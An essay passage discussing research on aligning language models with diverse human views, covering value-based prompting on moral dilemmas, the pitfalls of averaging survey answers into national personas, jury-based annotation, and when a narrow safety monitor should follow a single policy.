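In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that prompting models with values works better than prompting them with ages and genders. They asked models to judge 1,618 AITA dilemmas repeatedly and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts with the share among Reddit users. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 where users were evenly divided. Telling models to answer as people of particular ages and genders gave slightly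 worse results than the best models got without such instructions. Giving the model values that users often cite on the topic, with a new random selection each time, improved alignment by 64%. But the researchers needed thousands of people's written reasons to identify those values.

An average can also turn a country into a stereotype. If half a population thinks abortion is never justifiable (1 on the survey's scale) and half thinks it always is (10), the average is 5.5, a position nobody holds. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that averages overlook differences within a country, but their prompts present each country's average as a single person. "Mateo" from Mexico is "Not at all happy" and "Soren" from Denmark is "Not very happy", although surveys regularly find that most people in both countries are happy. The researchers may have read the answer scale backwards. Sampling real respondents'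 answers would avoid the false average and make such mistakes easier to notice.

Somebody must still choose the groups and their weights. Gordon and colleagues reply that somebody always does, since a majority vote gives the decision to whichever group is largest among the annotators. They want developers to publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it. This is better than a choice nobody noticed, but it doesn't give the developer any right to make the choice, and a developer could still try different juries until one approved the product.

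Including a view does not make it right. Singh and colleagues argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, the spread of labels is the correct target. That is true for predicting what people will say, but if 30% of annotators are prejudiced against a minority, that is no reason for a model that gives advice to be prejudiced 30% of the time. Gordon and colleagues admit that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. The best reply to this objection is that majorities can be prejudiced too, and keeping labels separate at least lets a developer find a prejudice and decide not to act on it.

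Some developers need a monitor that applies a single narrow view. Denton and colleagues accept that a dataset's makers may want annotators to set aside their own experience and apply a platform's policy. A monitor for requests to make nerve gas should not become more lenient because five of 12 jurors find such requests acceptable. The argument for a single view is much weaker when a developer claims that a monitor detects immorality in general, because no written policy defines what counts as immoral. Labels from different groups could still help the developer of a narrow monitor check whose harmless messages it flags most often.
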